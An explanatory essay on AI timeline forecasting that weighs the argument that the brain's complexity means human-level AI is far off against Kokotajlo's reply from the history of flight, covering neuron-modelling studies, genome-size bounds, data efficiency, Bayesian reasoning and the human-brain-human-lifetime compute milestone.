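# The argument that engineering surpasses nature without first replicating its complexity

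## Why the brain's complexity was taken as a sign that AI is far off

Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) argue that human-level AI must be a long way off because the brain is intricate and efficient, and has important features that nobody can yet explain or build. This is the brain-complexity argument. Others reply with the flight argument. They point out that aeroplanes flew faster and farther than birds, with heavier loads, before anyone could build a working bird or fully explain how one flies, and conclude that nature's complexity is little evidence of what a machine needs. The dispute affects AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is often transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

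The brain's signalling cells are called neurons. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, many of which are on its branching input fibres, the dendrites. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, on to other neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion synapses. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

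An artificial neural network is a very reduced version of this. Each of its units takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the offset b are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People often compare a parameter to a synapse. Units sit in layers, each of which feeds the next. To train a network, engineers start with random parameters, then have a computer repeatedly run examples through the network and adjust every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. They measure the computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Writers usually compare numbers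 this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a machine need not share every feature of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) opens with a 1952 remark by the mathematician Alan Turing, who said it was of no interest that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge". The disagreement is about which other features an engineer can ignore.

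The argument from the brain's complexity rests on three claims, which writers often fail to distinguish. The first is that the brain has an enormous number of parts, of many kinds, that affect one another. The second is that neuroscientists cannot yet explain how those parts produce perception or thought. The third is that the brain is efficient, since it runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less experience than a machine does. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, an airliner has millions of parts and its makers understand them, while ether is a simple molecule that has put patients to sleep since the 1840s, and researchers still debate how it works. In 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the example of flight to answer all three claims.

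### The complexity brake

The best-known statement of the argument was a reply to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil had predicted that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence altogether, would come in 2045. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that computing and related technologies improve exponentially. He therefore expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

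In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain science in Seattle, and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Ray Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* with an essay called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster computers achieve nothing without the right software, and that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In passages reproduced on *Existential risk from AI*, a website of argument maps, they wrote that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge and have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. Breakthroughs arrive irregularly, and some force researchers to reopen questions they had thought closed.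 Understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", they wrote in lines quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They did expect researchers to overcome this difficulty one day, since the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physics.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an outline by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasts, presents Allen and Greaves's argument as a process of elimination. The software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain will be too slow because of the complexity brake. Duplicating a brain fails for a related reason, since a scan records structure but a working model also requires knowing how each part behaves. AI research in 2011 looked far from building an equivalent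 from scratch and did not seem to be speeding up, and Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake applied to it as well.

Allen and Greaves's conclusion about AI depends almost entirely on that last claim. Even if they are entirely right about neuroscience and brain scans, human-level AI could still arrive early if engineers can build it some other way. The complexity brake is a generalisation from the study of natural systems. Applying it to engineering requires a further premise, that the designers of a mind must work through the same layers of biological detail as the scientists who explain one. AI Impacts judged that Allen had not given enough support to settle the matter, and that settling it would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI.

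Allen and Greaves use the example of software that simulates how a bird flies in various conditions. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comment that "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn't sufficient", because one also has to know how everything functions together. This is surely true of simulating a bird, but designing an aircraft is a different task.

Neuroscientists made similar complaints in those years, mostly about plans to copy brains. In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), David Linden, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, granted that the tools for collecting data about the brain improve exponentially but denied that insight keeps pace. His example was the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. Researchers found it a wonderful tool, but it had produced few moments of discovery. Linden was disputing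 Kurzweil's forecasts of nanobots inside the brain by the late 2020s and uploaded minds by the late 2030s. He expected science to solve the brain's mysteries eventually, and he did not discuss AI that engineers might build without copying the brain.

Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University went much further. "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it," he said, in remarks republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. He was claiming impossibility, but again about reproducing a brain. Dennis Bray, a physiologist at Cambridge, noticed the difference between copying a brain and building a machine. Bray (2011) thought that science was "still in the dark ages" on reproducing a working human brain, and that any network without something equivalent to development and learning would be empty of function, however large and fast. He added that perhaps this would not matter if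 progress was passing from humans to machines anyway. Training may be the kind of learning that Bray found missing.

### How much one neuron computes

Researchers have come closer to measuring the brain's intricacy than any other part of this argument. Tim Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, applied the argument from intricacy to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He listed features of the brain that a count of neurons and synapses leaves out, and thought that one of them alone added several orders of magnitude to the brain's complexity. He wrote that proteins process information even in a neuron that is not firing, and that neurons change which genes they use to suit their current task.

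Six years later, a team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem measured how large an artificial network had to be to imitate a single neuron. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London started from a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. They recorded the simulated cell's inputs and outputs millisecond by millisecond and trained artificial networks to predict the outputs, adding layers until the predictions were 99 percent accurate. That took five to eight layers and, in most of the networks, about 1,000 artificial units. David Beniaguev had expected three or four layers, according to Quanta Magazine. The team traced the difficulty to the NMDA receptors, molecules on the dendrites that make the cell's response to its inputs strongly nonlinear. When they removed these receptors from the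 simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Some readers concluded that if each neuron is a deep network, the brain computes far more than comparing synapses with parameters suggests. A writer in Nautilus concluded that simulating it at the biological level would take enormous resources. But Michael London, one of the three researchers, told Quanta that the relation between a network's depth and its complexity is not obvious, and that the figure of 1,000 units does not mean a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as a unit. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at University College London, pointed out that the team had compared one model with another, so real neurons might be more complex still.

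The number turned out to depend heavily on the imitator. The Jerusalem team's network needed about 10 million parameters. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that much of this reflected a poor match between that kind of network and what a neuron does. They took the same simulated cell and the same standard of accuracy in predicting spikes, and tried models with built-in memory:

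| Model imitating the neuron | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | about 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | about 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs grouped into branches | about 8,000 |

The best of these models has less than 0.1 percent as many parameters as the original. The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, so the number of parameters per input fell from nearly 8,000 to about six. That is still about six times the usual comparison's one parameter per synapse. Spieler and colleagues had added a handful of slowly fading memory values and a nonlinear way of combining inputs. Both ideas come from biology, but using them did not require modeling the cell's chemistry.

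Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports lower accuracy for human cells at every network depth tested. The measurements again use convolutional networks, so they are probably better evidence of how the two species rank than of how many parameters it takes to imitate a human neuron.

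Idan Segev, the third member of the Jerusalem team, wanted AI developers to replace each simple unit with a small deep network. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called it an open question whether this would bring any advantage. There is now some evidence that it can. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks in which the number of units and the complexity of each unit vary separately. With a fixed budget, the best design was between many simple units and a few complex ones, and as the budget grew, the best design had both more units and more complex ones. The cortex's elaborate neurons may well be a good use of resources, but that doesn't make them necessary, because a developer can still use simpler units in a somewhat larger network.

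### What the length of the genome can show

Kurzweil replied to Allen within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was paraphrasing. He answered the complexity brake with an argument he had used for years, that the brain's inherited design can hold no more information than the genome that carries it, so most of the brain's apparent intricacy must be repetition.

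Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, which makes 750 million bytes in total (Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million). Because much of the sequence repeats, he estimates that it compresses to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. A separate check on the 50 million is the share of the genome that natural selection tends to preserve by removing harmful mutations. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated that share at about 8 percent, or 60 million bytes, which is close to Kurzweil's compressed figure.

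In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil uses a figure of 23 million bytes for the genome and estimates that describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take a million times as much information. DNA therefore cannot list each connection. On his account, it specifies growth processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves, and the results repeat on a huge scale. For example, a module of four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement.

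The biologist P. Z. Myers had attacked this reasoning the year before in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, calling its premise utterly false. He wrote that the genome holds molecular tools and rules for using them, and that the brain comes about through interactions between cells, of which biologists understand only a tiny fraction. Even for a single protein, he argued, nobody can tell from its sequence what it will do in a cell. (DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the folded shapes of most proteins, which Myers named as a first step, but predicting their functions is a larger problem.) Kurzweil protested that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from DNA. Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that the size of a seed puts no upper bound on the complexity of what follows, just as counting the transistors in a processor doesn't show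 how much information went into an operating system and a shelf of computer games. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) observed that the two men at least agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer a brain by examining the genome.

Myers is right that a grown brain contains far more information than the genome. The extra information could come from the egg cell and its chemistry, from chance, or from experience. A builder does not have to design chance, and experience corresponds roughly to the data on which engineers train a network. So Kurzweil's bound does seem to limit what a designer must specify by hand, but a large exception is the cell's own complexity. The cell reads the genome somewhat as a computer runs a program, and a short program can depend on a very complex computer.

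Even a short design can be hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 16 bytes, but no computer could find it by trying all 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A design of 25 million bytes has 200 million bits, and the number of possible strings of that length has about 60 million digits. Engineers do not search blindly, and neither did evolution, which kept what worked. How long a search takes depends on how many designs would work and how well partial successes guide the search, and neither can be inferred from the genome's length.

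### Learning from little experience

The cost of that search is central to what is probably the most careful version of the brain-complexity argument. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put it forward in 2020, the year in which she also released a model for forecasting transformative AI. It concerns data efficiency, which means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and it has three steps:

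1. Transformative AI will have to learn new skills about as fast as people do.
2. Learning algorithms that people write by hand do not.
3. Evolution did produce such a learner, and took very many generations to do it.

If developers have to repeat a good part of evolution's search, they will need an enormous amount of training compute, the total number of operations that go into training. Transformative AI then can't be built until that much computing is affordable. Unlike Allen and Greaves, Cotra picks out a single ability of the brain, learning from little practice, and argues that a machine would need it because many valuable jobs, such as managing a company, offer few chances to practise.

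Two systems of the time illustrate the second step. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, learned through a league of competing agents, each of which went through up to 200 years of play. That is about 50 times the roughly four years of play a person would get by practising ten hours a day for ten years. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 225 billion words. That is over 200 times the roughly one billion words a person would hear in twenty years of listening to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day. Both systems are now old, and researchers have since measured the data efficiency of many others.

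These figures are harder to interpret than they look. A newborn arrives with whatever evolution has built in, whereas GPT-3 started from random parameters, so a fairer comparison might count some of the experience of the child's ancestors. Cotra's third step in effect does this. Also, the first step of the argument concerns how much experience a finished learner needs for its next skill, while the 200 years and the 300 billion tokens measure the experience it takes to make the learner. OpenAI presented GPT-3 as a system that could pick up simple new tasks from a few examples in its input, with no further training. If an algorithm that needs a great deal of data can produce a network that needs little, then the second step matters much less, and the question becomes how much training it takes to produce such a network. Cotra's argument gives a reason to expect that amount to be large, but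 it does not show that it must be anywhere near what evolution used.

In a 2016 paper, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that the brain evolved to learn by reducing many different cost functions, which are measures of error. On their hypothesis, these measures differ from region to region and change as a child develops. Inborn reward signals would then steer a general learning system toward faces, speech or the approval of other people at the ages when each is useful. A language model, by comparison, does most of its learning from one simple measure, its error in predicting the next token. Marblestone, who heads the non-profit Convergent Research, returned to the theme in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the end of 2025.

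If he is right, AI developers have overlooked something that would help their systems learn from less data. That doesn't tell us when AI will arrive. The proposal might even shorten an AI timeline, since working out a set of reward signals is a much smaller task than working out a brain, and developers could try to invent their own.

### Bodies, programs and brains

Other recent writers defend the brain's special character in ways that bear less directly on forecasts. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, from a 2026 book, the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that the brain is not literally a computer because it cannot be programmed. He calls a system programmable if a user can set some of its elements at will to get a chosen behaviour. A modeller does this with a model network by adjusting its parameters, which then stay fixed while the network runs. In the brain, synaptic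 strengths change as part of the same process as everything else. No outside user sets them, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess. Brette adds that evolution did not set the strengths either, because there is "no map of the brain in the genome", only proteins and constraints on development.

On that last point, Brette and Kurzweil nearly agree about the biology but draw different conclusions. Kurzweil takes the missing map as a sign that the design must be compact, while Brette thinks it shows that talk of design and programs misdescribes a living thing. If Brette is right, the computer is a poor model of the brain, but the argument about programming doesn't settle whether a computer can do what a brain does.

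In discussing what AI needs, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of an August 2025 workshop, lists several things that brains do and large language models do not. People update their long-term memories every day and mostly keep the old ones, while attempts to make language models learn continually have tended to damage what they learned before. Brains also use very little power, partly because their computation happens directly in their physical material instead of in a digital simulation. One of the paper's five authors, the Salk Institute neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, had agreed with Kurzweil in 2010 that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain.

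Fellous and colleagues present most of these as chances to improve AI, but they hypothesise that one of them, embodiment, is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They count a system as embodied if it senses its surroundings, acts on them and deals with the consequences, so a simulated body in a simulated world would qualify. They give no date for human-level AI. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that the "actual" kind may require a body. This distinction makes the hypothesis hard to test unless someone names a task that the actual kind could do and the simulated kind could not. Their main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But all of these agents also have cells and a metabolism, so the evidence alone doesn't show that the body is the part a machine would need.

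## The reply from flight: complexity in nature does not show that a machine needs it

AI researchers first compared their work with flight to argue about whether AI should imitate people, long before anyone used the comparison to argue about timelines. In 1995 Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, urged the field to give up the goal Alan Turing had set it in 1950. In Turing's test, as usually understood, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Hayes and Ford thought this was like defining artificial flight as making a machine that nobody could tell from a bird. A computer that hid its inhuman talents to pass would be like an aeroplane with a beak and feathers glued on.

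Hayes and Ford thought that when nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense to copy as much of a bird as possible and find out which parts mattered. But on their account, progress came when engineers gave up imitation and set functional goals. The Wright brothers separated the problem into power-to-weight ratio (power output divided by mass), lift, stability and control, and used devices that no bird has, such as vertical fins. The resulting machines were better than birds in some ways and worse in others. Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook of the field, where they joke that aeronautical engineers do not aim to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

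These writers argued about what AI should aim at and drew no conclusion about when it would succeed. Hayes and Ford even allowed that computers might never manage human conversation, and said this would not mean AI had failed. The argument is therefore compatible with human-level AI arriving soon, late or never. To get a date from it, one must also assume that the features engineers can leave out are the ones that would have taken longest to copy.

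### Shorty and Longs

In January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo used the comparison to argue about how soon AI might succeed. He was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes AI might bring. His *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents two imaginary debates, one about flying machines in the late 1800s and one about AI in 2021. In both, a character called Shorty expects success soon and a character called Longs does not.

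| | Flying machines, late 1800s | AI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's starting point | Birds are winged things that paddle through the air, so winged machines that paddle should fly | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks should think |
| Longs on missing detail | Air seeping between feathers, tiny eddies that a bird senses and corrects for | Chemistry inside neurons, the various signalling chemicals, the glial cells that surround neurons |
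| Shorty on what matters most | Engine power and engine weight | Network size and training time |
| Longs on unexplained abilities | Soaring without flapping, steering without crashing | Learning from little data |
| Shorty's forecast | A few years after engines match bird muscle for power-to-weight ratio | A few years after developers can train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime |

Kokotajlo copied some of Longs's lines about AI from a friend's objections to an early draft, then wrote the flight versions to match.

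The quantities in the third row are what Kokotajlo calls key variables, measurable quantities that make a design problem easier as they grow. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times as powerful, but Kokotajlo argues that many more designs would work with that engine, so an inventor would need less insight to find one.

Longs's last objection, in both debates, is about the search for a design. Evolution needed an enormous number of generations to produce birds and brains, so engineers might have to breed and test large populations of machines in the same way. Even if they could work faster, Longs thinks it presumptuous to assume they would be fast enough for the date of a hardware milestone to help with forecasting.

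In the data Kokotajlo's assistant collected, engines caught up with bird muscle around 1903, when people achieved powered flight. Kokotajlo had guessed this before seeing the data. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade of its invention.

Nearly everything the nineteenth-century Longs points out about birds is true. People did not understand soaring or control, and feathers do interact with the air in complicated ways, but flight was still near. Shorty is right about when it would arrive but wrong about the method, since the first successful aeroplanes did not paddle with their wings. The dialogue makes a good case that many true statements about nature's unexplained abilities can be made shortly before engineers succeed. It can't show how often that happens, because Kokotajlo wrote it knowing that engineers had achieved flight,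 and the same objections may have been just as true of projects that failed.

### Why evolution would build an intricate brain anyway

Kokotajlo also makes a more general argument that does not depend on birds. He thinks that if transformative AI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, "my brain would still look the way it does." He gives five reasons.

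1. Evolved creatures tend to puzzle us even where a simple design would work. Engineers were still without a comprehensive theory of flapping flight more than a century after the first aeroplanes.
2. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder. An animal does better with clever tricks that get the same ability out of a smaller brain.
3. An animal cannot easily get ten times the experience either, because a longer childhood offers more chances to be eaten before reproducing. Instincts are safer.
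4. The search for such tricks costs nothing extra. Millions of individuals live and die over millions of generations in any case, and each is a trial of a slightly different brain.
5. An able animal with no inborn goals might not bother to reproduce. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity is there to point its abilities at survival and offspring, and adds little to the abilities themselves.

A brain that used ten times its present 20 watts would need 200 watts, about twice what the whole human body uses at rest. Few animals could find that much extra food, but a single modern AI chip in a company's data centre draws more than 200 watts. Evolution and engineers thus work under very different limits, and a very intricate design that saves energy may be excellent for an animal but pointless for a machine.

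If, as the fifth reason suggests, much of the brain's structure serves to fix its goals, developers who leave it out may get a capable machine with goals nobody intended. Kokotajlo uses the word "alignment" here, which in AI means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers want. A machine may still need this complexity to be safe, even if it can be capable without it.

### What the brain's complexity is worth as evidence

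Kokotajlo calls the complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency of the brain "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI will be difficult to build. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives this phrase an exact meaning. Take two hypotheses, that AI is near and that it is far, and one observation, that the brain is complex. Then:

odds of far to near, afterwards = odds of far to near, before × P(complex brain | far) ÷ P(complex brain | near)

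The last part is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. It does not depend on how impressive the observation is in itself.

Kokotajlo gives no figures, but invented ones can show how the formula works. Suppose the odds start even, and a complex brain is 99 percent likely if AI is far and 95 percent likely if AI is near. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and the probability of "far" rises from 50 to 51 percent. If a complex brain is instead only 50 percent likely when AI is near, the ratio is 1.98 and the probability of "far" rises from 50 to 66 percent.

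| P(complex brain if AI is far) | P(complex brain if AI is near) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "far" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 66% |

Someone who updates to 66 percent has made no logical mistake. They think that if AI could be built soon, nature would probably have found a simpler brain. The two sides disagree mainly about this claim, which is more about evolution than about computers.

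Bayes' rule also explains why a longer list of features adds little evidence. A critic might mention how hard it is to imitate one rat neuron, then add glial cells, signalling chemicals, new neurons and so on. These observations are highly dependent on one another. If evolution routinely produces intricate designs, we should expect the other features once we have seen the first, so ten together are worth little more than one. If they were independent, ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.04 each would multiply to about 1.5 and raise the probability of "far" to 60 percent.

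AI could be near because a simple design is enough or because engineers will soon manage a complicated one, and the formula does not distinguish these cases. In the second case, a complex brain is no surprise. The doubtful figure is therefore the probability that evolution would produce a complex brain even though a simple, larger one would do the same job. For the 95 percent to be right, the simple design must have needed too much energy for an animal or been too hard to reach by small inherited steps, and natural selection must have no strong tendency towards designs that people find easy to follow. The energy figures support the first condition.

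### Whether selection makes simple jobs complicated

One way to test the claim about natural selection is to look at what selection produced for a task that engineers have a simple solution to. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes two such cases in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can.

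The first case comes from electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a computer to breed circuits on a chip that software can rewire. He kept the circuits that were best at telling one tone from another, varied them and repeated the process. The final circuit had only 37 logic gates, which hardly seems enough for the job. Digital designers use transistors as on-off switches, but this circuit did not use all of its transistors that way, and it seems to have relied on stray electrical influences between its parts. When he moved it to another chip of the same model, it behaved differently. An engineer would have solved the problem with more parts and could have explained what each one did.

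Byrnes's other example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of a lobster's or crab's stomach. Researchers have had its complete wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works. Its function, according to Byrnes, is to produce a rhythmic oscillation, which he could program in one line of Python. (He took the example from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and says that he did not check the research behind it.)

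Both cases suggest that selection readily produces baffling mechanisms for simple jobs. But the lobster case is less clear-cut than Byrnes makes it. A real ganglion has to keep its rhythm going when the water warms or cools, change it in response to hormones, and carry on while its cells replace their own proteins. One line of Python can produce the rhythm, but it does none of these other things. Some of the ganglion's complexity may therefore serve functions that "produce an oscillation" leaves out, and a short description of what a human brain does could leave out useful functions in the same way. The sample is also small, with only two examples, both picked by an advocate.

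AI itself provides better evidence on whether a mysterious brain must have had a complex origin. The program that trains a neural network is short, and engineers understand every line of it. The resulting network may have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can fully explain how it works, though we can inspect it. An adult brain would probably be just as hard to understand even if the procedure that built it were simple. So our failure to understand the brain is close to what we should expect whether that procedure was simple or complex.

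A figure of about 95 percent therefore seems reasonable for the general facts that the brain is intricate and hard to understand. It is less secure for particular features. Someone who thinks one feature is indispensable can accept the whole argument about evolution and still expect AI to be far off, but they need evidence about that feature. The best evidence would come from machines that lack it and fail.

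### Building a thing without understanding it

Byrnes mainly distinguishes between two projects that people often confuse. Explaining a brain means finding out what every part does and how. Building a brain-like AI, in his sense, requires only the high-level algorithms, which he thinks are much easier to find. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same. In his view, the useful part of the relation between the circuit's inputs and outputs cannot be impossibly complicated, even if the circuit itself is.

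He is most confident about the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, because he thinks it is a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and for choosing actions. If some detail of it improves prediction, there should be a reason we can understand. He is much less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, older regions that he thinks produce inborn reactions. An instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in 499 others would survive because it helped on balance, but there would be no simple explanation of what it is for.

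Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be far easier to understand than the entire design of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. An engineer trying to build human intelligence has a known target, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, while anyone explaining the whole worm has to work out which details are side effects and which ones save a worm's life once in five generations.

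Glial cells, which Longs says AI leaves out, illustrate Byrnes's point. Byrnes guesses that removing them would wreck many of the brain's computations, since evolution uses whatever is available. He also guesses that if glial cells had never existed, circuits with the same functions would have evolved without them. He admits that he knows almost nothing about glia. But if he is right, impairing a brain by removing a part shows only that this brain depends on the part, and is little evidence about whether a thinking machine would.

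This does not mean that Byrnes agrees with Shorty. He thinks AI developers need some of the brain's algorithms, and in 2020 he had a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that this would take perhaps a few decades. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) covers his reasons for thinking that brain-inspired approaches may be the most plausible route to AGI. He also expects the social instincts to be hard to understand and unnecessary for AGI, but very helpful for giving an AGI good aims. This fits Kokotajlo's fifth reason.

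Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Byrnes. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Developers have made much of their progress the same way, using gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. This argument doesn't depend on the analogy with flight. It responds to the claim, which Paul Allen and Mark Greaves relied on in 2011, that people must understand intelligence before they can build it.

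Yudkowsky and Soares find the lack of understanding alarming because they think it makes superintelligence much more dangerous without delaying it much. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of the supplement, they compare present-day AI to alchemy and ask whether a "chemistry" of AI is possible. The answer matters to them because it bears on whether anyone could build a superintelligence safely.

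An undated essay, *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, applies the same idea to flight. According to the essay, the Wright brothers did not really understand aerodynamics. Inventors began with a rough intuition from bird wings, built a crude machine, and improved machine and theory together until the theory was good enough to explain birds. The essay predicts that intelligence will follow the same path, with a theory of the brain coming last. Hayes and Ford instead credited the success of flight to a search for general principles. Imitation is unnecessary on either account, but if Hayes and Ford are right, AI researchers who lack general principles have more reason to worry about how long success will take.

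### What a sound version of the argument has to show

Kokotajlo rejects one pattern of argument from the brain, though he does not claim to have refuted every such argument. The pattern is roughly that the brain has some property X that seems important to how it works, nobody knows how to give X to an AI, and evolution took a long time to produce X, so transformative AI is not near. He objects that many properties would meet these three conditions even if transformative AI were near.

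To repair the argument, a critic has to show two things:

- **Necessity.** Transformative AI probably requires X. Aeroplanes turned out not to need flapping wings, the ability to soar, or a bird's ability to take off from rough ground.
- **Delay.** Developers will not work out X fairly soon after the key variables reach the required level.

The second condition matters because even a necessary feature will not delay progress for long if it becomes easy to find once networks are large enough. Kokotajlo gives three reasons why it might become easy to find. Developers can use computers to search for designs far more efficiently than evolution did, they can make the design problem easier by continuing to increase network size and training time, and they can apply ingenuity, including ideas borrowed from biology.

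A machine does not need the brain's low power consumption to do most paid work, because a company can buy far more energy than an animal could find in a forest. Byrnes estimated that a computer could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as his local minimum wage. Such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

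Data efficiency is harder to dismiss, and Kokotajlo uses it to show what a good argument would look like. Such an argument needs more than the observation that people learn from far less data than machines. His example extends Ajeya Cotra's argument to address both conditions, necessity and delay. The case for necessity is that AI could do call-centre work or drive trucks, where data is plentiful, but that these jobs would not transform the world. In jobs that might, a slow learner's experience would be out of date, or its mistakes would have done too much damage, by the time it had learned enough. The case for delay combines Cotra's point about evolution's search with the claim that larger networks need less data, but that the gain is too small for them to catch up with people after a few more orders of magnitude.

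Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but says he does not accept it yet. He made up some of its premises because they would persuade him if true, and a few seem false to him. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency and flight control. Energy efficiency turned out to be unnecessary, and control was not difficult enough to matter.

That last reply is weaker than the rest of the essay. The argument about data efficiency makes specific claims that researchers can check, for example by plotting how much data networks of different sizes need. The failure of similar arguments about aeroplanes is a reason to check these claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false. Kokotajlo's two conditions also leave the burden of proof entirely on those who expect AI to be far off. Shorty needs premises too, above all that size and training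 time are the key variables. Kokotajlo concedes in a footnote that the essay gives no reasons for thinking so.

### The human-lifetime milestone

The essay argues that the brain's complexity, by itself, is weak evidence that AI is far off. It also contains a much stronger claim, Shorty's prediction that transformative AI will arrive within a few years of what Kokotajlo calls the human-brain-human-lifetime (HBHL) milestone. This is the point in the growth of computing when developers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human childhood or lifetime.

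A common way to calculate the milestone is to multiply the brain's computing rate by the length of the training:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years. The figure for the brain comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* In one method, Carlsmith estimated how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and how many operations it takes to reproduce the effect of each, which gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Taking several methods together, he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

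| Assumed rate for the brain (FLOP per second) | Milestone for 10⁹ seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ |

The range is wide enough to move the milestone by many years. Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that the computer has the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. So the calculation leaves out what Shorty and Longs disagree about.

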